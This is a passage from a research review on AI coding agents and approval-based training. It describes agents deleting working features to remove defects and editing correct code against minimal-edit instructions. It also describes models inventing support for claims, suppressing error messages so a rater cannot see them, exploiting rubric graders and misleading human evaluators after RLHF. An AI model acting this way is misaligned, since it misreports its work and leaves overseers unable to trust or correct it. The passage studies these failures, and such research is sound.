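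In the trial, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes on fixes after review for each AI-assisted task and 9.7 minutes for each of the others, but the difference could easily be chance. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that Faros AI, a company that collects data on how software teams work, followed 22,000 developers. Faros found that individuals were still getting more done in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than those gains. One can't subtract the growth in bugs from the growth in output to get a net effect, and there was no control group. Still, one would expect this pattern if writing code faster had left more work for reviewers.

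### What maintainers do with agents' pull requests

Maintainers accept most of what agents submit. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, studied 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in early 2025. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of requests that the same people made without it. Of the merged requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the human ones went in without revision. Overall, projects merged 46% of the agent's requests and 53% of the human ones exactly as submitted.

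These figures make it hard to argue that agents mostly produce workslop. However, the comparison only covers people who had also made enough requests of their own to the same project. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 agent requests because they couldn't find a human match, so first-time contributors who submit AI-written patches are probably missing from the data.

The remaining 45.1% of merged requests needed revisions before they were merged. Nearly half of these revisions fixed bugs, 29.0% updated documentation and 27.1% reorganised the code. Claude helped with 41.1% of the revised requests. The agent's requests also had descriptions about six times as long, with a median of 355 words against 56. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that the extra detail could help reviewers, but it also gives them more to read.

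Rejections are harder to interpret than they look. Three teams read samples of rejected pull requests from AIDev, a large public collection of AI agents' work on GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) began with 33,596 requests, of which projects had merged 71.5%. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covered only requests to popular projects that had some human comment. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) covered only bug fixes.

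| Study | Rejected requests in sample | Visible fault in the code | Someone had already done the work | No real review or no visible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ehsani and colleagues | 600 | 22% | 23% | 38% |
| Peralta and colleagues | 353 | 36% | Not counted separately | 33% |
| Alam and colleagues | 326 | 39% | 22% | 9% |
| Watanabe and colleagues | 92 | 4% | 12% | 64% |

The categories don't match exactly, and the first three samples overlap in their source, so the table gives only a rough picture. In every sample, though, clear faults in the code account for well under half of the rejections. Peralta and colleagues conclude that rejection rates substantially overstate how often agents fail.

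If an agent doesn't check whether somebody has already solved a problem, it may write correct code that the project doesn't need, and a maintainer still loses time on the duplicate. The pull requests that nobody reviewed aren't evidence that the agents did useful work. Some may have been excellent, but some maintainers may have closed them at a glance because they had learned to expect poor work.

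A merge can also be misleading about how much an agent did alone. Peralta and colleagues read 364 merged pull requests and found that in 15.4% of them, a reviewer had asked for changes or made them. These changes often concerned missing tests or the project's own conventions. In 79.1%, they found no sign of back-and forth before the merge. Some of those requests needed none, but the record alone doesn't show whether a reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong or was busy and merged it without a careful look.

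### What turns up after the merge

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that repaired something an earlier one had introduced. These repairs are signs of *escaped defects*, errors still in the work when its author hands it over. Within 30 days, 3.68% of AI agents' merged pull requests had needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39.

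The agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% of the requests to repair it, and people opened 27.4%. The great majority of agents' merged work needed no known repair in the first month, but a repair only appears in the data if somebody noticed the fault. People usually have to review the repair too, so having an agent write it doesn't eliminate *rework*, the later effort that an escaped defect causes.

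Other faults don't prompt a repair soon, if ever. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, to check projects before and after they merged 1,210 bug fixes by agents. About 16% of the fixes introduced at least one new problem. Nearly nine in ten of the problems were "code smells", such as repeated text or needlessly complicated functions, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Only 48 were bugs, but many of these were serious, and nearly half involved calling a function with the wrong number of inputs.

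Cynthia and colleagues conclude that a merge does not reliably reflect the quality of the code. Their evidence supports this, since these fixes had all been merged. It does not show whether agents are worse than people, because the study has no human comparison. SonarQube detected no new problems in 84% of the fixes.

Anyone can check a speed improvement more directly, by running the code and seeing whether it got faster. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a change that the agent Devin proposed to the scheduling software Cal.com. Devin reported that a slow calculation now took about 70 milliseconds instead of six seconds, and it included a test. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the test, another approved the change, and the project merged it 1.1 hours after it arrived. The speedup may well be real, but neither maintainer reported measuring it.

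Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged performance fixes to see how often such claims hold. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. A maintainer who trusted the descriptions would therefore have been wrong about 12 of the 30. Fourteen of the fixes also changed how the program handled inputs that the tests didn't cover. The sample is small and includes only fixes that came with changes to tests, so the numbers may differ for agents' performance work in general.

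Maintainers did filter out some bad claims. Of 23 rejected fixes that Qi and colleagues managed to rerun, only six worked as described, although that test used rougher workloads, mostly built by agents. The maintainers seem to have relied on the agent's record. Acceptance rose from about a third to 70% as an agent built up a history in the project, while tests and measurements in the request made no detectable difference. Trusting a contributor with a good record saves time, and people do the same with each other, but it also gives a hollow claim from such an agent a fair chance of being accepted.

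### Projects that restrict AI submissions

Maintainers spend time reading even the pull requests they reject. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, the software developer Neil (2026) says that his project now tends to receive ready-made pull requests where people once described a problem. It also receives far more security reports, often with an AI-generated fix attached. He suspects that many of the senders want something to put on their GitHub profiles, which recruiters use to find candidates. A person can ask Claude to list interesting projects, find faults in them and submit the fixes without having used the software. A record of contributions therefore loses value as a signal, much as tailored job proposals did. Neil admits that his suspicion is cynical and that some contributors do care about the project.

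Projects have responded by reducing the rewards for submissions or restricting who can make them. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) reports that curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, has ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. GitHub now lets maintainers restrict pull requests to collaborators they have chosen. Ending the bounty should discourage people from sending in doubtful reports that take only minutes to produce, but it also means that people who find real flaws are no longer paid.

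Some projects ban AI-generated contributions. The website Open Source Says No listed 22 of them in November 2026. Immich, a photo manager, asks contributors "not to open PRs generated with an LLM". The stb code libraries refuse even bug reports that AI has helped to analyse, which would exclude a report of a real flaw that somebody found with Claude and then confirmed by hand. Bans are hard to enforce against people who don't disclose their use of AI, so, as with disclosure in offices, the burden falls mostly on honest contributors.

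Other maintainers are happy to use AI but don't want AI-written code from strangers. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes two projects, tldraw and Flue, that refuse all outside pull requests, partly because these are usually AI-generated. Their maintainers prefer to run their own agents. That makes sense if a stranger adds nothing to what the agent wrote, because a maintainer can get the same code by giving an agent the same instruction, and she knows what she asked for.

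By late June 2026, the software company Vercel had more than 1,000 open problem reports and almost 800 pull requests for its AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications. It now uses agents to work through the backlog. In the typical arrangement that MacManus describes, agents reproduce the problem, write a fix and review it before a person decides whether to merge it. People have less to read, but the person deciding still has to be able to tell whether the fix is good or only looks good.

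Restrictions can keep out useful work, because AI submissions seem to be getting better. Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a software library for text terminals, and estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) recalls that early AI fixes patched over symptoms and weren't worth merging, but says that over the past year they have begun "pretty much landing in the right ballpark". A blanket ban would now deprive him of useful fixes. This is one maintainer's account of one project, but it dates from November 2026, while most of the data on merged requests are from 2025.

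He is still angered by the "Promptsplainer", his name for a contributor who pastes a maintainer's objections into a chatbot and pastes back whatever comes out. A better model would improve the replies, but the maintainer would still be explaining the project to someone who isn't listening. Chiang points out another limit to restricting submissions. The attackers behind the xz backdoor and the Shai-Hulud worm published their malicious code from accounts that people already trusted. Fewer submissions give maintainers more time for each review, but someone still has to review the code.

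### Agents that fix correct code

Rules about who may submit code do not affect how an agent behaves once someone is using it. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested this behavior with Claude Code on 30 small pull requests, 25 of which contained planted defects. The agent had to review the changes, fix any problems they had introduced, keep its edits minimal and commit the result. Three models each worked on every request five times.

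In 44 of 125 runs, the largest of them, Claude Fable 5.1, got rid of a defect by deleting the new feature that contained it. Fable succeeded in 80% of its runs if the defect only has to be gone, but in 45% if the feature also has to survive and the code has to compile. Anyone who saw only the first figure would think the agent had done nearly twice as much useful work as it had.

The other five pull requests were correct and needed no change. Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code anyway in 64% of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in all of them. Fable edited the code in 80% of its runs and deleted the feature in the other 20%. The average change was between 8 and 22 lines. Some of these edits may have been harmless or matters of taste, but a maintainer would have to read each one to find out.

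The instruction was partly responsible for this. Telling an agent to fix "any problems" and commit the result implies that there are problems to fix and changes to commit. A new employee given the same orders might feel obliged to change something. The agents also couldn't compile the code or run tests, so they had no easy way to confirm that it worked. But they were told to make minimal edits, which for correct code means none, and deleting a working feature is hard to excuse under any interpretation of the instruction.

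Wynter, whose company sells an automated checker, also ran the agents with that checker and asked them only to fix what it reported. On the correct requests it reported nothing that needed fixing, and the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs. These agents therefore had nothing to do, whereas the agents working alone had been asked to look for problems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the checker from that of the instruction, as Wynter acknowledges. When comments from GitHub Copilot's AI reviewer replaced the checker's reports, Haiku and Sonnet each edited the correct code in 12 of 15 runs, so a second opinion did not help when it suggested more changes. A fairer test would give every agent the same request to review the code and tell it plainly that "no changes needed" is an acceptable answer.

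## Why would training on approval reward the appearance of good work?

The agents that edited correct code may only have been following a badly worded instruction. Training can encourage similar behaviour without such an instruction, because it relies on scores from people who usually look at the work briefly and never have to use it.

Developers want something like the business plan to have downstream value. A hurried rater who skims it can only rate its perceived quality, and training uses only the reward model's prediction of that rating, the proxy reward. The proxy reward can be too high because the reward model mispredicts the rater or because the rater misjudges the plan:

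proxy reward − downstream value = (proxy reward − rating) + (rating − downstream value).

More ratings help the reward model predict raters' judgments but don't correct the raters' mistakes, and a model that predicted those judgments perfectly would reproduce the mistakes too.

Training can then widen the gap. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example, in which a model can write three answers to a request:

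| Answer | How often the model writes it | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Anyone who tested this reward on ordinary output would probably be satisfied with it, since A beats B on both measures and C hardly ever appears. But C has the highest reward, so enough training will make the model write C every time. The average reward then rises from 0.55 to 0.64 while the average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.40.

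A little optimisation helps. If the developers sample four answers and keep the one with the highest reward, average quality rises to 0.84, mostly because A replaces B. If they sample 100, C appears in most batches and average quality drops to 0.47. Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in a 2023 experiment, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises. They replaced human raters with a fixed reward model so that they could measure the "true" reward throughout.

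Errors in a reward model do harm when it overrates some answers more than others and the language model can learn to write more of the overrated ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answers does no harm.

### What raters and reward models overrate

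People seem to overrate confidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate AI answers from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors in them. Refusing a request lowered an answer's rating the most, much more than factual errors did.

The researchers then told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously, without showing raters the instruction, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with the overall rating at 0.68, but this doesn't show that confidence caused the higher ratings, since a good answer may deserve to sound confident. The models date from 2023, but there is little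 reason to think crowdworkers have become better at spotting errors since.

Presentation also affects which work people prefer. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants compared an AI system's notes on a text with a person's. Sentence by sentence, they agreed with both about equally often. But 43.9% preferred the AI's notes overall and 23.4% preferred the person's, apparently because of the AI's style and structure. Clear structure helps readers, so this preference isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one if a rater takes structure as evidence that the content is right.

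Reward models have similar biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including one that led a standard ranking. All five scored a wrong answer lower when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than when it was stated plainly. Adding the phrase only to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in picking it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

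The reward models also favoured agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Most of the questions had a definite answer, which makes the bias easy to measure. The bias could be smaller or larger for work without a definite answer, such as a business plan.

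Reward models have often favoured long answers, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that bold text and exclamation marks can also raise a score. A general-purpose model used as a judge can favour long answers too. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o's choice between two answers differed from people's in 419 cases, and in 248 of those it chose a longer answer over a concise one that people preferred. But Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, now penalise long answers and sometimes prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

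Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so a biased reward model doesn't always make a language model overconfident. Still, developers can't assume that fixing the bias they know about will help.

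### A report with two gaps

Suppose a model has to write a report with ten claims and can find support for only eight. If it admits the two gaps, a rater who wanted a complete report gives it 0.5. If it invents support for the other two claims, the report looks complete and scores 1, unless the rater checks either of those claims and gives it 0.

If the rater checks two claims at random, the chance that she misses both invented claims is 8/10 × 7/9, or 28 in 45. The invented version therefore averages 0.62, compared with 0.5 for the honest version. With three checks, it goes undetected 7 times in 15 and averages 0.47, so the honest version scores higher. Training compares the scores of many reports and makes whatever scored higher more likely, so a model could learn to invent claims without intending to deceive anyone or working out these odds. Only experiments can show whether real models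 do.

The result depends on how well the rater recognises an invention and on whether the model can invent one claim without inventing the other. The table shows the average score for three kinds of invented report. The honest report always scores 0.5. In the last column, the model invents one claim and admits the other gap, which would score 0.75 if the rater never noticed the invention.

| Claims checked | Invents both | Invents both, but the rater recognises only half the inventions she checks | Invents one, admits one |
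|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Three checks are enough to make inventing both claims score worse than honesty, but inventing one still scores slightly better. If the rater recognises only half of the inventions she checks, she has to check six of the ten claims before honesty scores best.

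The scores themselves matter just as much. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) gives a general condition for when misreporting stops paying. Leaving aside the effort of writing each version, it comes to

chance of detection ≥ gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is what an unnoticed invention adds to the honest score and the loss is what a detected one takes away. In the example both are 0.5, so the rater has to catch more than half of the invented reports. If she gave the honest report 0.7, the threshold would fall to 30% and two checks would be enough. Raters could therefore remove much of the incentive to invent by being less disappointed when a report admits a gap.

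Exams can also reward the appearance of knowledge. If a test gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a student should always guess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep inventing facts partly because most evaluations reward guessing in this way, and proposes changing the scoring.

Harsher penalties for fabrications would also lower the threshold, as long as the rater keeps checking. In the economics of inspection, a larger penalty can lead inspectors to check less, because they expect fewer violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes a model of AI oversight in which this drop in checking cancels out the penalty's deterrent effect, so the amount of honest work depends only on what the checker gains and loses. This applies when the checker decides how often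 to check, so a developer can avoid it by fixing the number of checks in advance.

Which claims the rater checks also matters. Random checks are hard to evade, but a busy rater will naturally check the claims that the report presents as most important. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) analyses a similar rule for a model explaining which factors influenced its decision, such as a choice between job applicants. If auditors mostly check the factors that the model calls important, its best strategy is to call none of them important. If the developers then add a bonus for complete explanations, it does better by exaggerating factors that had no influence. Similarly, an assistant writing a report could put invented claims in the footnotes, where the rater is less likely to check them.

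### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater can check whether a claim in the example is true. With agents this is often impossible, because she sees only the final report or a log, not everything the agent did. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what approval-based training favours in that case, assuming that the rater forms a belief about what probably happened and rates the work accordingly.

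The rater may overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others. Lang and colleagues average each kind of error over everything an agent might do, and compare the agent that training selects with the best possible agent.

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the rater overestimates the selected agent's work more, and that it looks better to her than the best agent's work.
- *Overjustification* means that the rater underestimates the selected agent's work less, but that it is worth less than the best agent's work.

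They prove that if each outcome always looks the same to the rater, and training selects an agent that isn't the best while the best one doesn't look best, then the selected agent must show at least one of these faults. The selected agent looks better than the best agent but is worth less, so the gap between its appearance and its value must be larger. That gap equals the rater's overestimation minus their underestimation, so it can only be larger for the selected agent if the rater overestimates that agent more or underestimates it less.

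In one example of deceptive inflation, an agent has installed some graphics drivers and now tries to install CUDA, a programming toolkit. The rater sees only a log. The agent can run the installation normally, so that a failure leaves an error message, or it can suppress the message. Suppose the installation works half the time. Success is worth 11 points in total, a visible failure −4, and a hidden failure −5, because the user would rather know. Normal logging is then worth 3.5 points on average and suppressing errors 3.0.

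After a hidden failure, however, the log shows only the drivers. The rater can't tell whether the installation failed or the agent stopped after the drivers, and she would give stopping there 1 point. If she thinks these equally likely, she values the log at −2, which is better than the −4 she gives for an honest error message. Suppressing errors therefore looks worth 4.5 points on average, and training selects it. She would rate honest logging higher only if she were more than five-sixths sure that a log showing only the drivers meant a hidden failure.

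In the overjustification example, an agent has installed Python and can also install NumPy, a mathematics library. Success earns another 5 points, failure loses 1, and the chances are again even. The log normally records failures but not successes. The agent can switch on a much longer log that records everything, but the user doesn't want to read it, so success then earns only 4 points. Installing NumPy is worth 2 points on average with the normal log and 1.5 with the longer one.

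A suspicious rater who sees no mention of NumPy may think there is only a 10% chance that the agent installed it. She then values a quiet success at half a point, and the quiet installation looks worth −0.25 on average. The verbose installation still looks worth 1.5, so training selects it, and the user gets pages of logs proving that NumPy was installed, though she would have preferred a quiet installation.

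A trusting rater does even worse in this example. If she is 90% sure that silence means success, an agent that never tries to install NumPy appears to have earned 4.5 points by doing nothing. Real logs and reports are more complicated, and we can't tell from the theory which of an agent's habits come from training. For example, the long descriptions on Claude Code's pull requests may or may not be overjustification.

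Lang and colleagues also assume that the rater's beliefs stay the same however the agent behaves. If she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the agent behaved, its work would on average be as good as it looked to her. Real raters do become suspicious when they discover failures, but they discover fewer of them when the agent suppresses error messages.

### Automated graders and scoring guides

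Developers can also have another AI model do the rating. For hard-to-check tasks, they often give this grader a scoring guide, or *rubric*, that lists what a good answer to each request should contain. This works better than asking for a general impression because the grader has to look for specific things. But the grader can misread the rubric, which can also leave out what matters.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied both problems by training a small model to answer medical and scientific questions. They used either a weak or a strong AI grader and had three leading AI models re-examine its decisions. With the weak grader, all three rejected 39% of the newly awarded medical credits early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders mistakenly gave credit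 for two required points when the answer made only one, for claims the answer only implied, and for being on the right topic. A hurried human reader would probably make these mistakes too.

Even the strong grader could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Items that rewarded an answer for containing something accounted for 90.2% of the rubric weight, and only 8.6% went to items that checked whether claims were true or penalised unwanted content. It is much easier to list the facts and warnings an answer should include than every way it might mislead or ramble. Under a rubric like this, the business plan would get full marks for including market figures and a comparison with competitors, whether or not they were true.

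Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the model trained with the strong medical grader to the original. When given the rubric, the three leading AI models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained about one point for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. The trained model's answers are close to workslop as described, though AI judges made all of these comparisons and nobody tried to use the answers.

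Experimenters can also plant a bias in the reward to test whether a model learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a model bonus points for answers with a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and its score excluding the bonus points stalled or fell. The model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

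In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance. It found the bonus soonest when good answers already tended to include the feature. If that holds generally, polish should be among the easiest features for a model to exploit, because polish and good work often occur together.

Models can learn to praise their own work without being deliberately trained to do so. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when its answer lacked the requested derivation. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a model trained with one automated grader ended 133 of 541 answers with a summary or an assessment of its own work, compared with 10 before training. Models trained with other graders did so 15 to 23 times, so the habit depends heavily on the grader.

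Training is less likely to reward the mere appearance of good work when a task has reliable tests. A program either sorts a list or doesn't, and praise for the program won't change the test result. But *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts automatic checks among the proxies too, because a test covers only what somebody thought to test. If a test uses three inputs, a program that stores the three right answers will pass. Work that passes can also have ordinary faults that involve no gaming, as METR's maintainers found.

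Tests are still much better than impressions when they cover most of what the user wants. Once somebody notices a missing case, a developer can add a test that catches the same trick every time.

### What could close the gap

One remedy is to use expert raters, who should help most when they can see an error in the work itself, such as a drug dose that is far too high. But experts still miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors in the ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four. To find an error message that an agent has suppressed, even an expert needs access to the agent's full record or to the computer it was working on.

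Longer checks catch more errors if the reviewer has something reliable to check against. Lijo gave an AI reviewer financial briefs with planted errors and let it look up lines in the companies' accounts. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. People may benefit too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that annotators who spent more time reviewing AI suggestions were more accurate, although this may be because careful people take longer.

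A modest increase in checking may not be enough. In the report with two gaps, a second check lowers the reward for inventing from 0.80 to 0.62, but inventing still earns the higher reward. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better to collect fewer ratings and check each report thoroughly, at least for work in which invented content would be harmful. For a forecast or a strategy, even a thorough check leaves much uncertain, and the developer may have to wait for the outcome before asking for a rating.

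The most hopeful objection is that a company whose assistant produces hollow work ought to lose customers. This market pressure should work if buyers find out how good the work was, know which assistant produced it and can easily switch. Programmers who run an assistant's code every day are in roughly this position. Buyers of business plans and research summaries are more like patients or car owners, who often can't tell even afterwards whether a treatment or repair was necessary. Economists call such services *credence goods*.

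Competition alone does little to keep sellers of credence goods honest. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) uses a standard model in which sellers who face no liability provide the cheap service and charge for the expensive one, and the market produces half as much total income as it does when sellers are liable. The model leaves out reputation, which gives a large AI company a reason to be careful. But *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) notes that smaller AI providers have less reputation to lose, and that carmakers and banks have exploited customers' ignorance despite heavy regulation.

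In offices, the person who sends the work usually chooses the assistant, and the recipient has to fix any problems. Lin would have had no reason to switch tools while his managers liked his reports. A company would put much more useful pressure on the developer if it tracked how long its staff spend fixing such reports and used that figure when renewing the contract.

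## Has training on approval been shown to make models more misleading?

Whether developers need that kind of pressure depends on how approval-based training affects their models. A misleading answer is weak evidence that the training caused it, because models can write misleading answers before they are trained this way. A proper test gives the same model tasks with known answers before and after the training, and counts how many of its mistakes people accept each time.

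Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks. In the reading task, the model gets a long passage and a question with two possible answers, and has to pick one and argue for it. In the programming task, it writes a program to solve a competition-style coding puzzle, and the program counts as correct if it passes a full set of tests, 34 on average. The study used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both small models from the 2023 generation with seven billion parameters each.

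Wen and colleagues trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments about similar passages. The other was more general and learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models. The researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming. People in a pilot study had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed its two easiest tests.

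People then judged answers from before and after the training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes for each reading question and could see the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

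| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. More generous evaluators alone would not explain the rise in approval. They would accept more right answers as well as more wrong ones, and about half of the reading answers were right, so their error rate would stay about the same. Instead it rose, and with the task-specific reward the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. They weren't trying less hard, either. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

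### How the wrong answers got through

Before the training, the reading model often argued badly for its wrong answers. In one case it began by defending answer A and ended by defending B. After the training, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Asked about open-access publishing, it supported its answer with what looked like quotations full of economic figures. The evaluator agreed because "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model also picked out real fragments from a passage when they seemed to support a wrong answer, which could mislead even evaluators who looked them up.

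After training, the programming model wrote wrong programs that passed all of an evaluator's three to five tests, whereas before training its wrong programs typically failed the first one. Its programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and had fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first.

In one example, the program written before the training passed 58.3% of the full tests, and the program written after the training passed 26.8%. The earlier program would surely be the better one to repair, but its clear structure let the evaluator find its mistake and reject it. The later program was hard to follow, so the evaluator relied on a few tests, all of which the program passed.

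As a check, Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness itself. These models answered correctly more often, and evaluators accepted their wrong answers much less often than those of models trained on the imperfect rewards. So the imperfect rewards, rather than further training alone, seem to have made the models more misleading.

### The missing stories

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) re-ran the experiment's code for the reading task, intending to build on it. Their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

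Chandna and colleagues traced this to how the code handled the passages, which are mostly stories. The passages average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), but during training the code cut each one off after roughly a tenth of that. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the questions could no longer be answered from the shortened ones. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, with none of the story.

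A model can't learn to be right under these conditions, because it usually can't determine the answer and the reward model can't check whether its answer is correct. Training can only make the model's arguments sound more convincing. The paper presented its setup as standard practice, but no competent developer would knowingly train a model on questions it had no means of answering.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup for the general reward. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. During training, the model's reward increased and its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%.

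They also put the missing-story problems back while keeping the newer model and the other changes. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, so the improvement clearly depended on having the full story. But reward hacking, which they define as reward going up while accuracy goes down, did not return. This doesn't fit their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing stories. The newer model or the reasoning step must have mattered too, but they did not test these separately.

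Their definition is also stricter than the original claim by Wen and colleagues, who reported that approval rose while correctness barely changed. A model whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance still resembles that result. Nobody showed the model's answers to people, so we don't know whether it would have misled anyone.

The repaired version has the same gap. A model can be right more often and still argue more persuasively when it is wrong. Suppose evaluators accepted 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards, as in the original study. With accuracy rising from 49% to 72%, the share of all answers that were wrong but accepted would fall from about 24% to 20%. Readers would be slightly better off overall, but the remaining mistakes would be harder to catch. The real figures could be better or worse.

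Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, the task-specific reward version, or the programming experiment. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had an academic budget. They argue, reasonably, that the task-specific version should have the same problems, since its reward model didn't see the story either. For programming, they checked only lengths, and found that the experiment's code cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The token limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They would still be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the programming result.

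Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because people with little time don't check long documents either, so a reward model without the story imitates a hurried rater. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that smaller companies may not be able to afford anything else. The first point has some force for workslop, since somebody who skims a business plan without opening its sources is in much the same position as that reward model. But a reader of the paper could hardly have known that this was the experiment. A table in the appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, and the language model did receive part of it.

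The reading result is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. It shows that when neither the model nor the reward model has the information needed to determine what is true, training can produce arguments that mislead people who have the full text. This matters because many real requests leave out information the model needs. The result doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect when the information is there.

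The programming result has held up better. The error rate rose for nine of the ten evaluators, although with so few people the result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). But the model was trained to pass two easy tests, chosen because they resembled what a hurried reviewer would check, and not to win anyone's approval. The result is good evidence that training on weak checks produces work that gets past reviewers whose checks are also weak, but only indirect evidence about training on ratings.

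### Claims that stop following beliefs

A model might mislead people because it is confused, or because its claims no longer depend on the information it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these two causes in *Machine Bullshit*. The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

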